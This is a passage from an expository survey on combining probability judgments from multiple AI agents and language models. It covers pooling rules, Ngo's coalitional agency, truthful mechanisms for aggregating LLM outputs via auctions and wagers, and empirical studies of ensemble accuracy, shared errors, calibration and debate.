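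If a pool gives every entrant equal weight, a member can gain influence without misstating any probability by entering copies of itself. If the first member of the pair above enters three copies of itself, it has three quarters of the weight. The pooled probability of its favourite then rises from 0.42 to 0.64 in the logarithmic pool and from 0.45 to 0.63 in the linear one. The multiplicative pool instead treats each copy as a separate source of evidence, so three copies of an agent that is 80% sure of something, starting from even odds, would make the composite 98% sure.

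If copies of a model have to share one member's weight, an operator can't gain influence by adding more of them. But this rule only works if the composite can recognise the copies, and an operator can make that difficult by running the same model under several names with small differences between them. Checking the reports for accuracy wouldn't help, since every copy reports what it believes.

### Ngo's coalitional agency

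Richard Ngo doubts that a coalition should have a single utility function, partly because its members might lie. For members who maximise expected utility, Harsanyi's standard answer is that the coalition should maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. Ngo considers Alice and Bob, who each value cake in proportion to how much they get. If one of them has more weight, the coalition gives that person every cake. If their weights are equal, it doesn't care who gets the cake, so the slightest outside incentive could turn it against either of them.

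Alice and Bob could toss a coin for control, but an expected-utility maximiser never strictly prefers a coin toss to both of its possible outcomes. The loser would also have a strong reason to break the deal. Ngo's underlying objection is that once the two have merged into a weighted sum, the new agent doesn't respect their interests separately. They might want it to value fairness between them, but no choice of weights would make it do so.

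The weighted sum also rewards lying. An outsider who knew both utility functions could average them, but Alice can learn Bob's utilities only by asking him. Since utilities have no common scale, Bob could double his influence by doubling every number he reports.

Ngo therefore wants coalitions to adopt *incentive-compatible* decision procedures, meaning ones that each member does best by following. His simplest examples include giving each member sole charge of one type of decision, letting a randomly chosen member make each decision, and voting between two options. He wants the members to bargain over the procedure instead of the outcomes, because a procedure also covers decisions they can't foresee.

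His best-known example is the cake-sharing rule in which one person cuts and the other chooses. It lets each person secure half the cake by their own valuation, but a straightforward cut isn't always the cutter's best move. Suppose half the cake is chocolate and half is vanilla, the cutter likes both equally, and the chooser cares only about chocolate. A cutter who knows this can put slightly more than half of the chocolate in one piece and everything else in the other. The chooser takes the first piece, leaving the cutter with almost three quarters of the cake.

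Ngo's more detailed proposal starts from active inference, where an agent settles conflicting predictions by averaging them, weighted by precision. Subagents could manipulate that average by anticipating one another's responses, so he replaces it with a different mechanism for each of three tasks.

For predictions about the world, he proposes a prediction market. A contract might pay 1 if there is a flood, and a subagent that puts the probability of a flood at 0.5 would buy it at 0.3. Subagents can specialise in what they know best, and they profit from correcting inconsistent prices, such as prices for "flood" and "no flood" that don't add up to 1.

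He prefers an auction for choosing actions. A trader can profit from predicting one step of a plan, but a plan usually succeeds only if one party controls all its steps. If the agent chose the plan with the highest claimed value, subagents would overstate the value of their plans. In an auction, they bid for the right to carry out a plan and collect the reward it earns, so a rational subagent never bids more than the reward it expects.

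Ngo proposes voting on values, because no later event shows which values were correct, so a market couldn't settle bets on them. He favours a random ballot, which picks one vote by chance and adopts that voter's favourite option. A voter who can't make deals with others does best by naming its true favourite, since its ballot matters only if it is picked.

Members can do better by making deals. If A and B at the reservoir vote for their favourites, a dry week and a flood each have a probability of one half, and each agent's expected welfare is −1.83. If both agree to vote for a normal week, each gets −1.14. But if B keeps the deal and A secretly votes for a dry week, A does better still, at −0.79, so the deal has to be binding. Ngo expects pairs of subagents to form coalitions through such deals, and coalitions to merge into larger ones, but acknowledges that bargaining gives voters a reason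 to open with extreme positions to win larger concessions.

The resulting agent's beliefs are the market's prices, and its goals are the probabilities that the vote assigns to outcomes. It can judge a plan by how far the plan's expected results diverge from the vote. The theory of Lee, Kondor and Ngo uses a single distribution for beliefs and goals, but this design keeps them separate, so Agent B could buy contracts on a flood while voting against having one.

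Ngo conjectures that ideal bargaining between expected-utility maximisers would often lead to something like this design. He sees support in Critch's result that members with different beliefs should bet their influence on those differences. The result supports betting, but Critch assumes honest members, so it gives little reason to expect bargainers to arrive at rules that enforce honesty.

*Coalitional agency*, an earlier essay by Ngo, also discusses what makes an agreement binding. It treats an agent's goals as subagents that understand their situation and bargain over how the agent will develop. A goal that gained influence early might keep it even after other subagents became much more intelligent. But a later version of the agent may face great pressure to break a burdensome promise made by a less intelligent earlier version, which couldn't have predicted whether the promise would hold.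 Ngo tentatively answers that an agent that breaks its past self's commitments has no grounds to expect its future self to keep the commitments it makes now. He leaves open whether this reasoning is strong enough to hold a coalition together.

### Objections to coalitional agency

One critic argued that the cake example misjudges agents whose utility is proportional to cake. Such agents could agree to give every cake to whichever takes fewer resources to supply. If each expects to be that agent half the time, each gets slightly more than twice its even share half the time and nothing otherwise, which averages out to more cake than an even split. If the agents instead had diminishing returns to cake, maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities would divide the cake between them anyway. On this view, an ideal bargain can already produce a single satisfactory agent that maximizes expected utility.

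Ngo accepted the calculation but replied that it fails if the bargaining is even slightly less than ideal. Each agent would have a reason to misstate the cost of supplying it, and perhaps even to deceive itself about that cost. An agent that discovered it would get no more cake would have a reason to leave. Third parties could also interfere, for example if a friend of Alice's offered the coalition cheap pies on the condition that Alice eats them. Ngo thinks these problems, which the standard theory treats as messy details, are hints that the theory is missing something. The critic had already expressed more sympathy for objections based on imperfect information than for the cake example.

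Another critic argued that two merging agents should want a Pareto-optimal agreement, which they can reach by becoming one agent that maximises some weighted sum of their utilities, sometimes after a coin toss to choose the weights. This is a strong argument if the members have the same beliefs. If they don't, then by Critch's theorem the weights must shift with the evidence, so the merged agent no longer has the fixed utility function the critic had in mind. The argument also depends on knowing the members' utilities, and Ngo is concerned that they aren't known.

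A third objection was that coalitional structure is unnecessary. An ordinary agent could choose to listen to other agents and do what their coalition would endorse, without being built from them. It would decide which computations to heed and commit to using their results before it knew them. Ngo compared this to claiming that economists don't need the concept of a company because individuals could contract with one another separately. Companies remain a useful unit of analysis because a single personnel policy governs many relationships and can itself be fought over politically. He added that picking out an individual agent already means deciding which cluster of parts to count as one agent.

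The critic answered that a theory that treats coalitions as agents should treat individuals as agents too, and that individual agency may already include what Ngo hopes to get from coalitions. The disagreement is mostly about which description is more useful. Under either description, an agent that listens to others still has to know whether they are telling the truth.

### Bidding for the next token

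Economists and computer scientists have worked out rules that keep members honest in more detail for members that can pay. In *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues (2023) consider advertisers that each have a language model and want to influence a shared text. Before each token, the auctioneer gets a next-token distribution from every model and averages them, with weights proportional to the advertisers' bids. The auctioneer then draws a token from the
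 combined distribution, calculates the payments and adds the token to the text.

The researchers assume that each advertiser wants to match a target distribution, but little else about its preferences. If an advertiser's own distribution is (0.6, 0.4), it prefers (0.7, 0.3) to (0.8, 0.2), because both miss its target in the same direction and (0.7, 0.3) is closer. The researchers make no assumption about whether it prefers (0.5, 0.5) or (0.8, 0.2), which miss in opposite directions. Under the log-probability welfare of Lee and colleagues, the advertiser would instead prefer (0.8, 0.2) to (0.7, 0.3), because more probability on its favourite is always better.

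Dütting and colleagues require that a higher bid always gives the bidder a distribution it likes at least as much. The linear pool meets this condition, but they show that the logarithmic pool does not, using the distributions (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4). Both advertisers want the first token to have a probability of 0.5, but equal bids give it 0.56. An advertiser that raises its bid from zero therefore moves the first token away from its target while bringing the other two closer. If welfare were measured by log-probability, the linear pool would fail the condition too. A member that assigns an outcome a probability of 0.6, pooled with one that assigns it 0.9, would lose by bidding more, because its bid would pull the pool down towards 0.6.

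The payments extend the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose an advertiser wants a token to have a probability of 0.8, and a rival that bids 1 wants it to be 0.2. If the advertiser also bids 1, the linear pool gives the token a probability of 0.5. The auctioneer then draws a random number between 0 and 1 to choose the token, using a rule under which, for any given number, raising the advertiser's bid can only switch the result from the other token to this one.

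- In 20% of cases the token would have appeared even with a bid of zero, and the advertiser pays nothing.
- In 30% of cases it appears only because of the bid, and the advertiser pays the smallest bid that would have produced it.
- In the other 50% of cases the other token appears, and the advertiser pays nothing.

The average payment is 0.116. Writing q(b) for the token's probability at a bid of b, the average payment in general is

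$$z(b) = \int_0^b \big[q(b)-q(b')\big]\,db'.$$

A small increase in the bid raises this payment at the rate b q′(b). If an extra unit of probability is worth v to the advertiser, its net gain from bidding more grows at the rate (v − b) q′(b). This rate is positive until b reaches v, so the advertiser does best by bidding its true value.

This argument applies only to the bid, not to the reported distribution. Dütting and colleagues assume that the auctioneer has the advertisers' real models, because they consider language models too opaque for anyone to misreport their distributions usefully. But in the example, exaggerating lets the advertiser pay less for the same result. If it reports that it wants the token with certainty and bids 1, the pool gives the token a probability of 0.6, at an average payment of 0.155. With an honest distribution, it would have to bid 2 and pay 0.259 to get the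 same probability.

The researchers tried both pools on a version of Google's Bard model, prompted to write ads for two fictitious companies, Alpha Airlines and Beta Resort. As Alpha's share of the bids fell from 1 to 0, the text went from advertising only Alpha to advertising both and then only Beta. The linear pool mentioned both when Alpha's share was between 0.75 and 0.4, while the logarithmic pool did so only at 0.5 and 0.45. When two hotels competed, the linear pool mixed up the names Gamma Hotel and Beta Resort to produce "Gamma Resort" and "Beta Hotel", as might be expected from a rule that in effect picks one model at random for every token. The texts show that bids can steer the output smoothly, but no advertiser in the demonstration chose its bids strategically.

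### Paying to influence a whole reply

Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, object that advertisers care about whole replies. One of them might pay for every word of a sentence that recommends cheap flights, then lose the bid for the word that names the airline. Their own mechanism, called MOSAIC, lets advertisers misreport their entire models and makes it unprofitable to do so. It works in four steps:

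1. A language model writes several candidate replies to the user's question. It can use short descriptions of the advertisers so that some candidates mention them.
2. Each advertiser reports a reward for every candidate. It can derive the reward from its own model, as the logarithm of how much more probable the reply is under that model than under a reference model that serves the user.
3. The mechanism draws one candidate at random. A candidate's chances rise with its total reward and with its probability under the reference model.
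4. Each advertiser pays an amount that depends on how its report changed those chances.

With many candidates, the draw approaches the distribution that maximises the advertisers' total expected reward minus τ times the divergence from the reference model. The constant τ sets how strongly the mechanism protects the user. If $r_i$ is advertiser i's reward and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model, that distribution is

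$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\tau}\sum_i r_i(y)\Big).$$

Two of the older pools are special cases of this formula when the rewards come from n advertisers' own models. Setting τ to n gives the equal-weight logarithmic pool of those models. Setting τ to 1, as Soumalias and colleagues did in their tests, gives the multiplicative pool with the reference model as the common prior.

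The payment makes honesty optimal for any fixed set of candidates. Let $\pi_{-i}$ be the distribution over the candidates if advertiser i stays out. An honest advertiser's expected reward minus its payment is

$$U_i(r_i) = \tau \ln \sum_y \pi_{-i}(y)\,e^{r_i(y)/\tau}.$$

This function is convex, and its slope with respect to the reward for a reply is the probability that the mechanism returns that reply. An advertiser that reports $\hat r_i$ instead of $r_i$ gets the value at $r_i$ of the function's tangent at $\hat r_i$. A convex function never lies below its tangents, so lying can't yield more than $U_i(r_i)$, which is what the advertiser gets by reporting truthfully. The better-known Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments charge each participant for the harm it does to the others, but they guarantee honesty only if the mechanism finds the exact optimum. That is impractical for a language model,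 whereas MOSAIC's guarantee holds even with few candidates.

The pair with the policies (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) illustrates how the payment works. The three outcomes are candidate replies, and the reference model gives each a probability of one third. In this example, τ is 2, which produces the logarithmic pool, and the second member reports honestly.

| First member's choice | Probability of its favourite | Expected reward | Payment | Reward minus payment |
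|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out | 0.21 | −0.77 | 0 | −0.77 |
| Joins and is honest | 0.42 | −0.32 | 0.24 | −0.56 |
| Joins and reports (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.72 | +0.30 | 1.22 | −0.92 |

The lie still gets the first member its favourite far more often, but the price leaves it worse off than if it had stayed out.

Soumalias and colleagues explain that no mechanism that keeps members honest and uses this distribution over replies can guarantee every participant a result above zero. Rewards have no lower limit, so an adjustment large enough for everyone would have to be infinite or depend on the member's own report, and that dependence would bring back the incentive to lie. They do prove that an advertiser gets a result above zero if all its rewards are positive, and zero if all its rewards are zero.

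However, if the candidate replies are the same either way, an advertiser always does at least as well by joining as by staying out. Staying out gives it the same result as joining and reporting a reward of zero for every reply, and honest reporting does at least as well as any other report. In practice the candidates may change when an advertiser stays out, because the model that writes them no longer sees that advertiser's description.

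A member's willingness to join is limited evidence that the auction benefits it. Without the auction, the reference model alone would reply, and each member in the example would expect −0.51. Both members prefer the auction's replies, which they value at −0.32, but each pays 0.24, which the platform keeps, for a gain of only 0.19. Each joins because the other's influence would hurt it if it stayed out, though both would prefer that the auction didn't exist.

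The researchers tested the mechanism on 50 questions with 25 random seeds each, using Llama 2 with two simulated advertisers per question. When the advertisers' descriptions were available, choosing from four candidate replies gave results closer to the optimum than choosing from 20 without descriptions, and 20 with descriptions nearly reached it. Without descriptions, the replies rarely mentioned the advertisers and their rewards didn't improve, but with descriptions the advertisers gained on average from taking part. This comparison is approximate because the researchers estimated what an absent advertiser would have received from the replies that didn't name it. The experiments measured replies and payments, not whether advertisers report honestly, so the argument for honesty depends on the proof.

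### Wagers as weights

Forecasters offer a designer something that advertisers don't, because later events show how good each report was. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, let each language model submit a forecast and a wager. The wagers serve as weights in a linear or a logarithmic pool. After the outcome, a model that wagered w receives

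$$w\,(s - b - c\,w),$$

where s is its own score under a strictly proper rule, b is a baseline built only from the other models' forecasts and wagers, and c is a positive constant that makes large wagers expensive.

The forecast affects only s, so a model does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others do. If it expects to beat the baseline by A, its best wager is A/(2c) and its expected payout is A²/(4c). With c = 0.5, for example, a model that expects an advantage of 0.2 wagers 0.2 and expects to receive 0.02. A model that expects no advantage wagers nothing, loses nothing and has no weight. Participation is therefore more fully voluntary than in the advertising auction, because staying out has a payout of exactly zero. In an earlier mechanism of this type, a participant's best wager was either zero or the maximum, which gives the pool little information about how much weight the participant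 deserves.

If the baseline is the average of the others' scores, someone who knows their forecasts can submit the matching pool of those forecasts with a small wager. Unless the others all agree, this guarantees a profit, because the matching pool always beats their average score. Using the score of the others' pooled forecast as the baseline removes this opportunity, but then a rival's improvement can sometimes raise a model's payout. With either baseline, the organiser may have to subsidise the payouts, up to a limit that doesn't depend on the number of models.

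The formula doesn't stop a model from entering copies of itself. The cost c w² rises faster than the wager, so splitting a wager between two copies lowers the total cost. Suppose the other models have wagered 1 in total, c is 0.5 and a model's expected advantage is 0.1. A single entry would wager 0.1, for an expected gain of 0.005. If the baseline is the average of the others' scores, two copies would wager about 0.09 each, for a combined expected gain of 0.0084 and nearly twice the influence. The earlier mechanism doesn't reward splitting a wager in this way, though copies could still get around a limit on each participant's wager.

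Luo and colleagues ran the scheme on question-answering and forecasting tasks with four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, two of them specialised in medicine. Each model had a small added network that learned from past payouts how much to wager. The researchers report that the pooled forecasts were about as good as those of methods with central access to all the models' internal states. The forecasting models stayed fixed, so the experiments show that models can learn when their forecasts deserve weight, but don't test whether a model that could learn to lie would report honestly.

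### Members with a stake in the decision

The proof that members report honestly when they wager assumes that they care only about their payouts. Agent B at the reservoir also cares about what the composite does with the forecast. Suppose the composite releases water if the pooled probability of a flood is at least 0.4. B believes 0.5 and Agent A reports 0.25, so an equal-weight linear pool gives 0.375 and the composite holds the water. If B reports 0.55, the pool reaches 0.4 and the composite releases the water. The lie lowers B's expected quadratic score by only 0.005, and B would accept that loss to protect the villages.

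*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies a remedy that Craig Boutilier published in 2011 to agents whose reports decide which of them receive a scarce resource. In Boutilier's remedy, the composite pays each expert compensation that cancels its stake in the decision, and adds a strictly proper score. Once B is equally well off whether the composite holds or releases the water, only the score gives B a reason to choose one report over another. The compensation has to be exact, so the composite must know how much B cares about the decision, and B could lie about that too. The 2026 paper adds a payment based on audits to strengthen the incentive for honesty when the compensation is only approximate.

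All these schemes also require members to have something to pay with. Separate AI systems may have owners with money, but a tendency inside a network has none, and the most obvious substitute is influence over later decisions. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) builds a joint text token by token using fairness criteria, without bids or payments. That suits members who can't pay, but it removes the payments that discouraged exaggeration in the auctions.

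A sound payment rule makes honesty the best choice, but language models don't always choose it. In *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), agents played students ranking the places they wanted under deferred acceptance, a standard matching procedure in which a truthful ranking is always optimal. Agents from all four model families misreported. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), however, found that rules of this kind mostly led agents to tell the truth and worked closer to the designer's intentions than they do with people, although the strength of the effect depended on the model and the prompt. It suggests that some agents misunderstood the rules or reasoned too strategically about them. Designers therefore need to test such a rule on the models that will use it, with the prompts those models will receive.

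## Evidence from groups of language models

A pooling rule combines probability distributions, but a language model answers questions in words. Researchers who pool language models therefore need to get a distribution from each model, match answers that differ only in wording, and check the resulting probabilities against questions with known answers.

### From text to probabilities

*Multi-agent decision making* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons to distrust a model's next-token distribution as a measure of its beliefs. First, an answer often has several tokens, and the probability of the first is only a partial guide to the probability of the whole. Second, even when the answer is a single letter, the model may put nearly all its probability on other words. In the paper's example, the word "The" has a probability of 0.9 and each of the letters A to D has 0.01. Rescaling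 the letters' probabilities to sum to 1 gives each ¼, which doesn't indicate which answer the model would go on to give.

*Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) tries two other measures. The first is the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer, corrected for how probable the answer is when the model sees no real question. The second is the average of the model's replies when asked three times how sure it is. Both measures give the model's confidence in one answer, not a distribution over all the answers.

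Another method is to ask a model the same question repeatedly and count its answers. *CUSP* (Yu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) samples ten answers from each of several vision-language models, which take an image and text as input. An answer that appears seven times gets a probability of 0.7. Ten samples give a coarse estimate, and an answer with a true probability of 0.05 has a 60% chance of never appearing. It then gets a probability of zero, which would veto it in a logarithmic pool. The linear pool, which *CUSP* uses, suits this method better because it has no vetoes.

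For multiple-choice questions, a simple program can extract the chosen letter from each answer. For free text, CUSP uses another language model to group answers with the same meaning. This grouping can decide the result. Suppose the pooled probabilities are 0.40 for "a bus", 0.35 for "a truck" and 0.25 for "a red truck". "A bus" wins if the three answers stay separate, but "a truck" wins with 0.60 if the model groups the two truck answers.

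The probabilities also need to be *calibrated*, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Zhang and colleagues use a separate model to score how strongly each sampled answer implies each option, then train a small network on a few hundred labelled examples to turn the scores into probabilities. Multiplying the models' scores together without this training produced only marginal gains. The logarithmic and multiplicative pools are especially sensitive to bad calibration because one very overconfident member can outweigh several sensible ones. A designer whose agents forecast rare events may not have enough past cases to calibrate them.

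### How well pooled models answer

Yu and colleagues tested CUSP on 600 image questions from two benchmarks, ScienceQA and MMMU-Pro. They formed every possible group of two or more models within each of three classes and gave each model in a group equal weight. The table gives the average accuracy. The "most consistent" model is the one whose ten answers varied least on a given question.

| Models | Average single model | Most consistent model | Majority vote | Linear pool |
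|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight small open models | 66.3% | 78.5% | 71.9% | 79.3% |
| Six large open models | 88.4% | 89.1% | 91.5% | 94.0% |
| Six commercial models | 71.0% | 71.6% | 74.0% | 79.7% |

The linear pool can beat a vote because it keeps the strength of each model's preference. Suppose two models give a wrong answer probability 0.6 and the right one 0.4, while a third gives the right answer probability 1. The wrong answer wins the vote two to one, but the pool gives the right answer probability 0.6. However, the table compares the pool with the average model, not with the best one, which a designer could use alone if they knew which it was.

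The pool also helps to identify questions that the group is likely to get wrong. The entropy of a linear pool splits exactly into two parts:

$$H(P) = \sum_i \beta_i H(P_i) + \sum_i \beta_i\,\mathrm{KL}(P_i\,\|\,P).$$

The pool's entropy is the sum of the members' average uncertainty and their conflict, which is measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If two models are each evenly split between the same two answers, the pool has an entropy of 0.69 nats, all of it from uncertainty. If each model is certain of a different answer, the entropy is the same but all of it comes from conflict. The first group may need more information, while the second may need someone to check which model is wrong.

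Yu and colleagues evaluated each quantity by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5. In groups of three, the total entropy, rescaled for the number of possible answers, scored 0.764 for small models and 0.906 for large ones. Conflict alone did best for commercial models, at 0.819. Neither total entropy nor conflict can detect a mistake that all the models make confidently.

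The signal was much weaker when the models collected evidence for another model that gave the final answer. That system answered 63 of 100 questions correctly, and the best AUROC from the pooled entropy was 0.619. With only 37 failures, differences of about 0.01 between this measure and the others mean little.

*SCOOP* (Yu, Jalaian and Bastian, 2026) instead weights each model in inverse proportion to its entropy. On ScienceQA, groups of three models with 72 to 78 billion parameters reached an AUROC of 0.866, compared with 0.789 for the average single model, 0.757 for majority voting and 0.732 for the most consistent model. But a model can be consistent and wrong, and its weight under this rule grows without limit as its entropy approaches zero. CUSP uses equal weights partly for this reason. In its tests, weighting by uncertainty was competitive in small groups but improved less as the groups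 grew.

Zhang and colleagues multiplied the calibrated probabilities of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different family. Their justification starts from a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. If we can produce one signal from another by discarding detail or adding noise, the original is at least as useful for every decision. The result of a vote or a debate depends only on what the agents know, so it can't be more useful than all of their information. The same limit applies to the product of their probabilities, so the case for multiplying over debating has to come from the experiment.

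| Accuracy (%) | Professional medicine | Formal logic | Sentence completion | Common sense | Human preferences | Medical entrance exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.2 | 58.7 | 82.7 | 83.0 | 55.7 | 57.7 |
| Majority vote | 84.9 | 61.9 | 80.3 | 85.3 | 56.3 | 61.7 |
| Vote over five answers per model | 86.0 | 70.8 | 82.3 | 86.0 | 57.3 | 61.7 |
| Two-round debate, all models see all answers | 86.0 | 70.6 | 82.7 | 85.0 | 58.7 | 62.0 |
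| Logarithmic pool, learned weights | 85.7 | 72.0 | 78.3 | 86.7 | 53.7 | 63.2 |
| Product of probabilities | 87.9 | 73.7 | 84.3 | 88.0 | 59.0 | 64.7 |

The product came first on all six benchmarks, but sometimes narrowly. Zhang and colleagues ran twelve versions of debate, and the product beat the best version for each benchmark by one to six questions, on test sets of 126 to 300 questions.

The experiment also can't distinguish the product from the equal-weight logarithmic pool, because both give the highest probability to the same answer and differ only in how high that probability is. The logarithmic pool with learned weights did worse even though it could have learned equal weights, which suggests that a few hundred examples were too few to learn good weights.

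### Mistakes the members share

Averaging helps most when the members' mistakes are unrelated. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. For 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

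Kim and colleagues found that when models erred, those from the same company or with the same architecture more often gave the same wrong answer. So did accurate models, even after accounting for company and architecture, so using models from several companies only partly prevents shared mistakes.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a stronger pattern on a single subject. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but a majority vote does not identify which one.

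Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured the limit on questions with numerical answers. They gave 529 estimation problems to 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, collected 2.51 million answers and measured each error in powers of ten. An answer's error has a part that the model repeats whenever it sees that question, and a part that varies from one attempt to the next. Averaging removes only the second part. The repeated part made up a median of 90.6% of the variance in errors, and the number of independent answers to which N answers are equivalent is

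$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho},$$

where ρ is the correlation between errors. With ρ at 0.906, thirty answers from one model are worth about 1.1 independent answers. For answers from different models, ρ was 0.591, so thirty are worth about 1.65. However many answers we add, the number can't exceed 1/ρ. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves a related limit for groups with equally correlated errors, in which the chance of a wrong answer need not fall to zero as the group grows.

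Teams of thirty copies of one model had an error a median of 1.7% lower than that of a single copy. If the answers had been unbiased on every question, the reduction would have been 74 to 79%. Teams that mixed five models of similar accuracy did better, with an error 6.6% below that of teams drawn from each model separately. But none of the 4,928 mixtures that Fortuna and Bertalanič tried was significantly better than the best team of identical models.

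Mistakes in the answer key could produce the same pattern, because good models would all be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of their questions as possibly having such mistakes. Removing those questions changed the models' average shared error by only 5.3%, so mistakes in the key explain little of it.

Much stronger models have the problem too. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on open-ended mathematics problems. Every model was wrong on 17 of the 330 problems (5.2%). Any system that returns one of its members' answers, such as a vote or a program that picks the best model for each question, must also fail on those problems. Before building such a system, a designer can therefore grade the models' answers to sample questions and estimate the most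 it could gain over the best single model.

The usual statistic, the average correlation between pairs of models, can't reveal this limit. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time. In one case, either exactly one is wrong or all three are, and the four patterns are equally likely. In another, either none is wrong or exactly two are, again with four equally likely patterns. In both cases, the errors of every pair of models are uncorrelated, but all three fail together a quarter of the time in the first case and never in the second. In Chen's data, a standard model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 models would fail on about 2% of the problems, less than half the actual rate. The estimate is rough because it depends on only 17 failures.

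Chen's ceiling need not limit a pool of full distributions, because the pool's most probable outcome can be one that no member ranked first. In the second week at the reservoir, for example, the logarithmic pool gave the highest probability to a normal week, which neither agent ranked first.

### Overconfidence

Shared mistakes affect a group's confidence even more than its answers. The multiplicative pool counts shared evidence once for each member, while the logarithmic pool is no more confident than its members when they all report the same probabilities.

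Elahi and colleagues measured where real pairs of models fall between these extremes. They tested 30 pairs of open models, six on each of five benchmarks. The two models answered separately, exchanged their reasoning and answered again. A model's second answer replaced its first only if the model's confidence had risen enough. The method then added the models' log-odds if the models agreed, or subtracted one from the other if they disagreed, and multiplied the result by a discount w.

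For a question with two options, a discount of 1 gives the multiplicative pool with an even prior, and a discount of ½ gives the equal-weight logarithmic pool. Elahi and colleagues chose the discount that best fitted held-out questions. It was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, with a median of 0.65. The median discount would give a pooled probability of 0.86 for the two agents that each gave a jammed sluice gate a probability of 0.8, compared with 0.80 from the logarithmic pool and 0.94 from the multiplicative pool.

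For their main method, the discount reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.100 to 0.055 when confidence came from token probabilities, and from 0.112 to 0.063 when the models reported their own confidence. Elahi and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to evidence that the two models share. Some of it could also come from their rule for keeping second answers, because selecting answers whose confidence has risen tends to favor inflated confidence.

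These results support a pooling rule between the two pools, closer to the logarithmic one for models like these. The right discount depends on how much the members' information overlaps, so a designer would have to re-estimate it after changing the models or the task.

### Pooling or discussion

In a typical debate between language models, each model sees the others' answers and may revise its own. Fortuna and Bertalanič cite *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) as finding that most of the gains from debate come from voting over the models' answers rather than from the exchange.

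Their own results on estimation problems support this. Three rounds of debate reduced the spread of answers within a team by 93%, which made the team look much more certain, but left the error that all the answers shared nearly unchanged. Models that revised their answers without seeing anyone else's improved at least as much as models that debated.

Zhang and colleagues found more support for debate, perhaps because their five models came from different families. Two rounds of debate beat the simple majority vote on five of the six benchmarks. But taking more samples helped nearly as much. Averaged over all six benchmarks, a vote over five answers from each model scored 74.0%, compared with 74.2% for debate.

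Debate can also make answers worse. Elahi and colleagues had pairs of models debate, then compared each pair's results with those of its better model answering alone. On a combined measure of precision and recall, debate raised scores by 4.4 points on college-level exam questions but lowered them by 3.3 to 8.2 points on the other four benchmarks, which included judging a writer's stance and detecting hate speech. Allowing debate only when the models disagreed at first avoided most of the losses. Debate still helped estimate confidence. When Elahi and colleagues removed it and combined only the first answers, the method was much worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

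After a discussion between agents, the final answer alone is a poor guide to how much to trust it. *UMAS* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout on five benchmarks and two discussion formats. Detecting errors from the final answer's log-probability gave an average AUROC of 0.62 for one model and 0.63 for the other. Averaging the log-probabilities of every reply in the discussion raised these figures to 0.71 and 0.70, and adjusting each agent's confidence for the confidence of the agents it had listened to raised them to 0.74 and 0.75.

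In *Belief-Calibrated Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking for Complex NLP Tasks*, Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025) use confidence to decide when a discussion should stop. Seven agents talk for up to three rounds, stopping early if more than two thirds of them agree and those agents hold more than 80% of the group's total confidence. On hard tasks, the researchers report accuracy gains over the best earlier methods of 2.23% in mathematics and 3.95% in general knowledge. They measure confidence from the model's output probabilities, so a confidently wrong model can still end the discussion too early.

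In most of these debates, every model sees the whole question. Communication matters much more when the agents know different facts. In Chu and Shen's task about whether a product matches an order, each agent's probability was exact, but pooling the probabilities gave only 44 right answers out of 60. A language model given the agents' facts instead got all 60 right.

Chu and Shen also tested whether asking a question first helps. One agent held a table of up to 64 service decisions, and another knew which entry mattered. Within a limit of 64 tokens, two Qwen models answered all 100 cases correctly when the second agent sent its query first, and 74 when the first agent had to send entries without knowing the query. A compact code that fitted the whole table into one message removed the difference.

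Communication also caused errors. A smaller model, Gemma, failed to send the query in 32 of 50 exchanges. The larger Qwen model received a complete table of 1,024 entries but answered only 22 of 25 cases correctly until the researchers let it reason for longer. Pooling probabilities avoids these errors, so it is the better choice when the probabilities contain all the relevant information.

### Whose goals the group serves

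All of these studies score the group's answer, its confidence, or both against an answer key or a known probability. The members have no separate interests, so the experiments are a modern version of Stone's problem, in which the group agrees on how to value the outcomes. The studies provide good evidence about accuracy but little about whether a member with its own goals should join.

A more accurate forecast can leave a member worse off. Suppose Agent A gives a flood a probability of 0.1, Agent B gives it 0.5, and floods follow in 30% of the weeks when the group holds the water. The equal-weight linear pool gives the correct probability, 0.3. If the composite releases water only when the probability is at least 0.4, it holds the water, and the villages flood in 30% of those weeks. Agent B, acting alone on its less accurate forecast, would have released the water and kept the villages dry.

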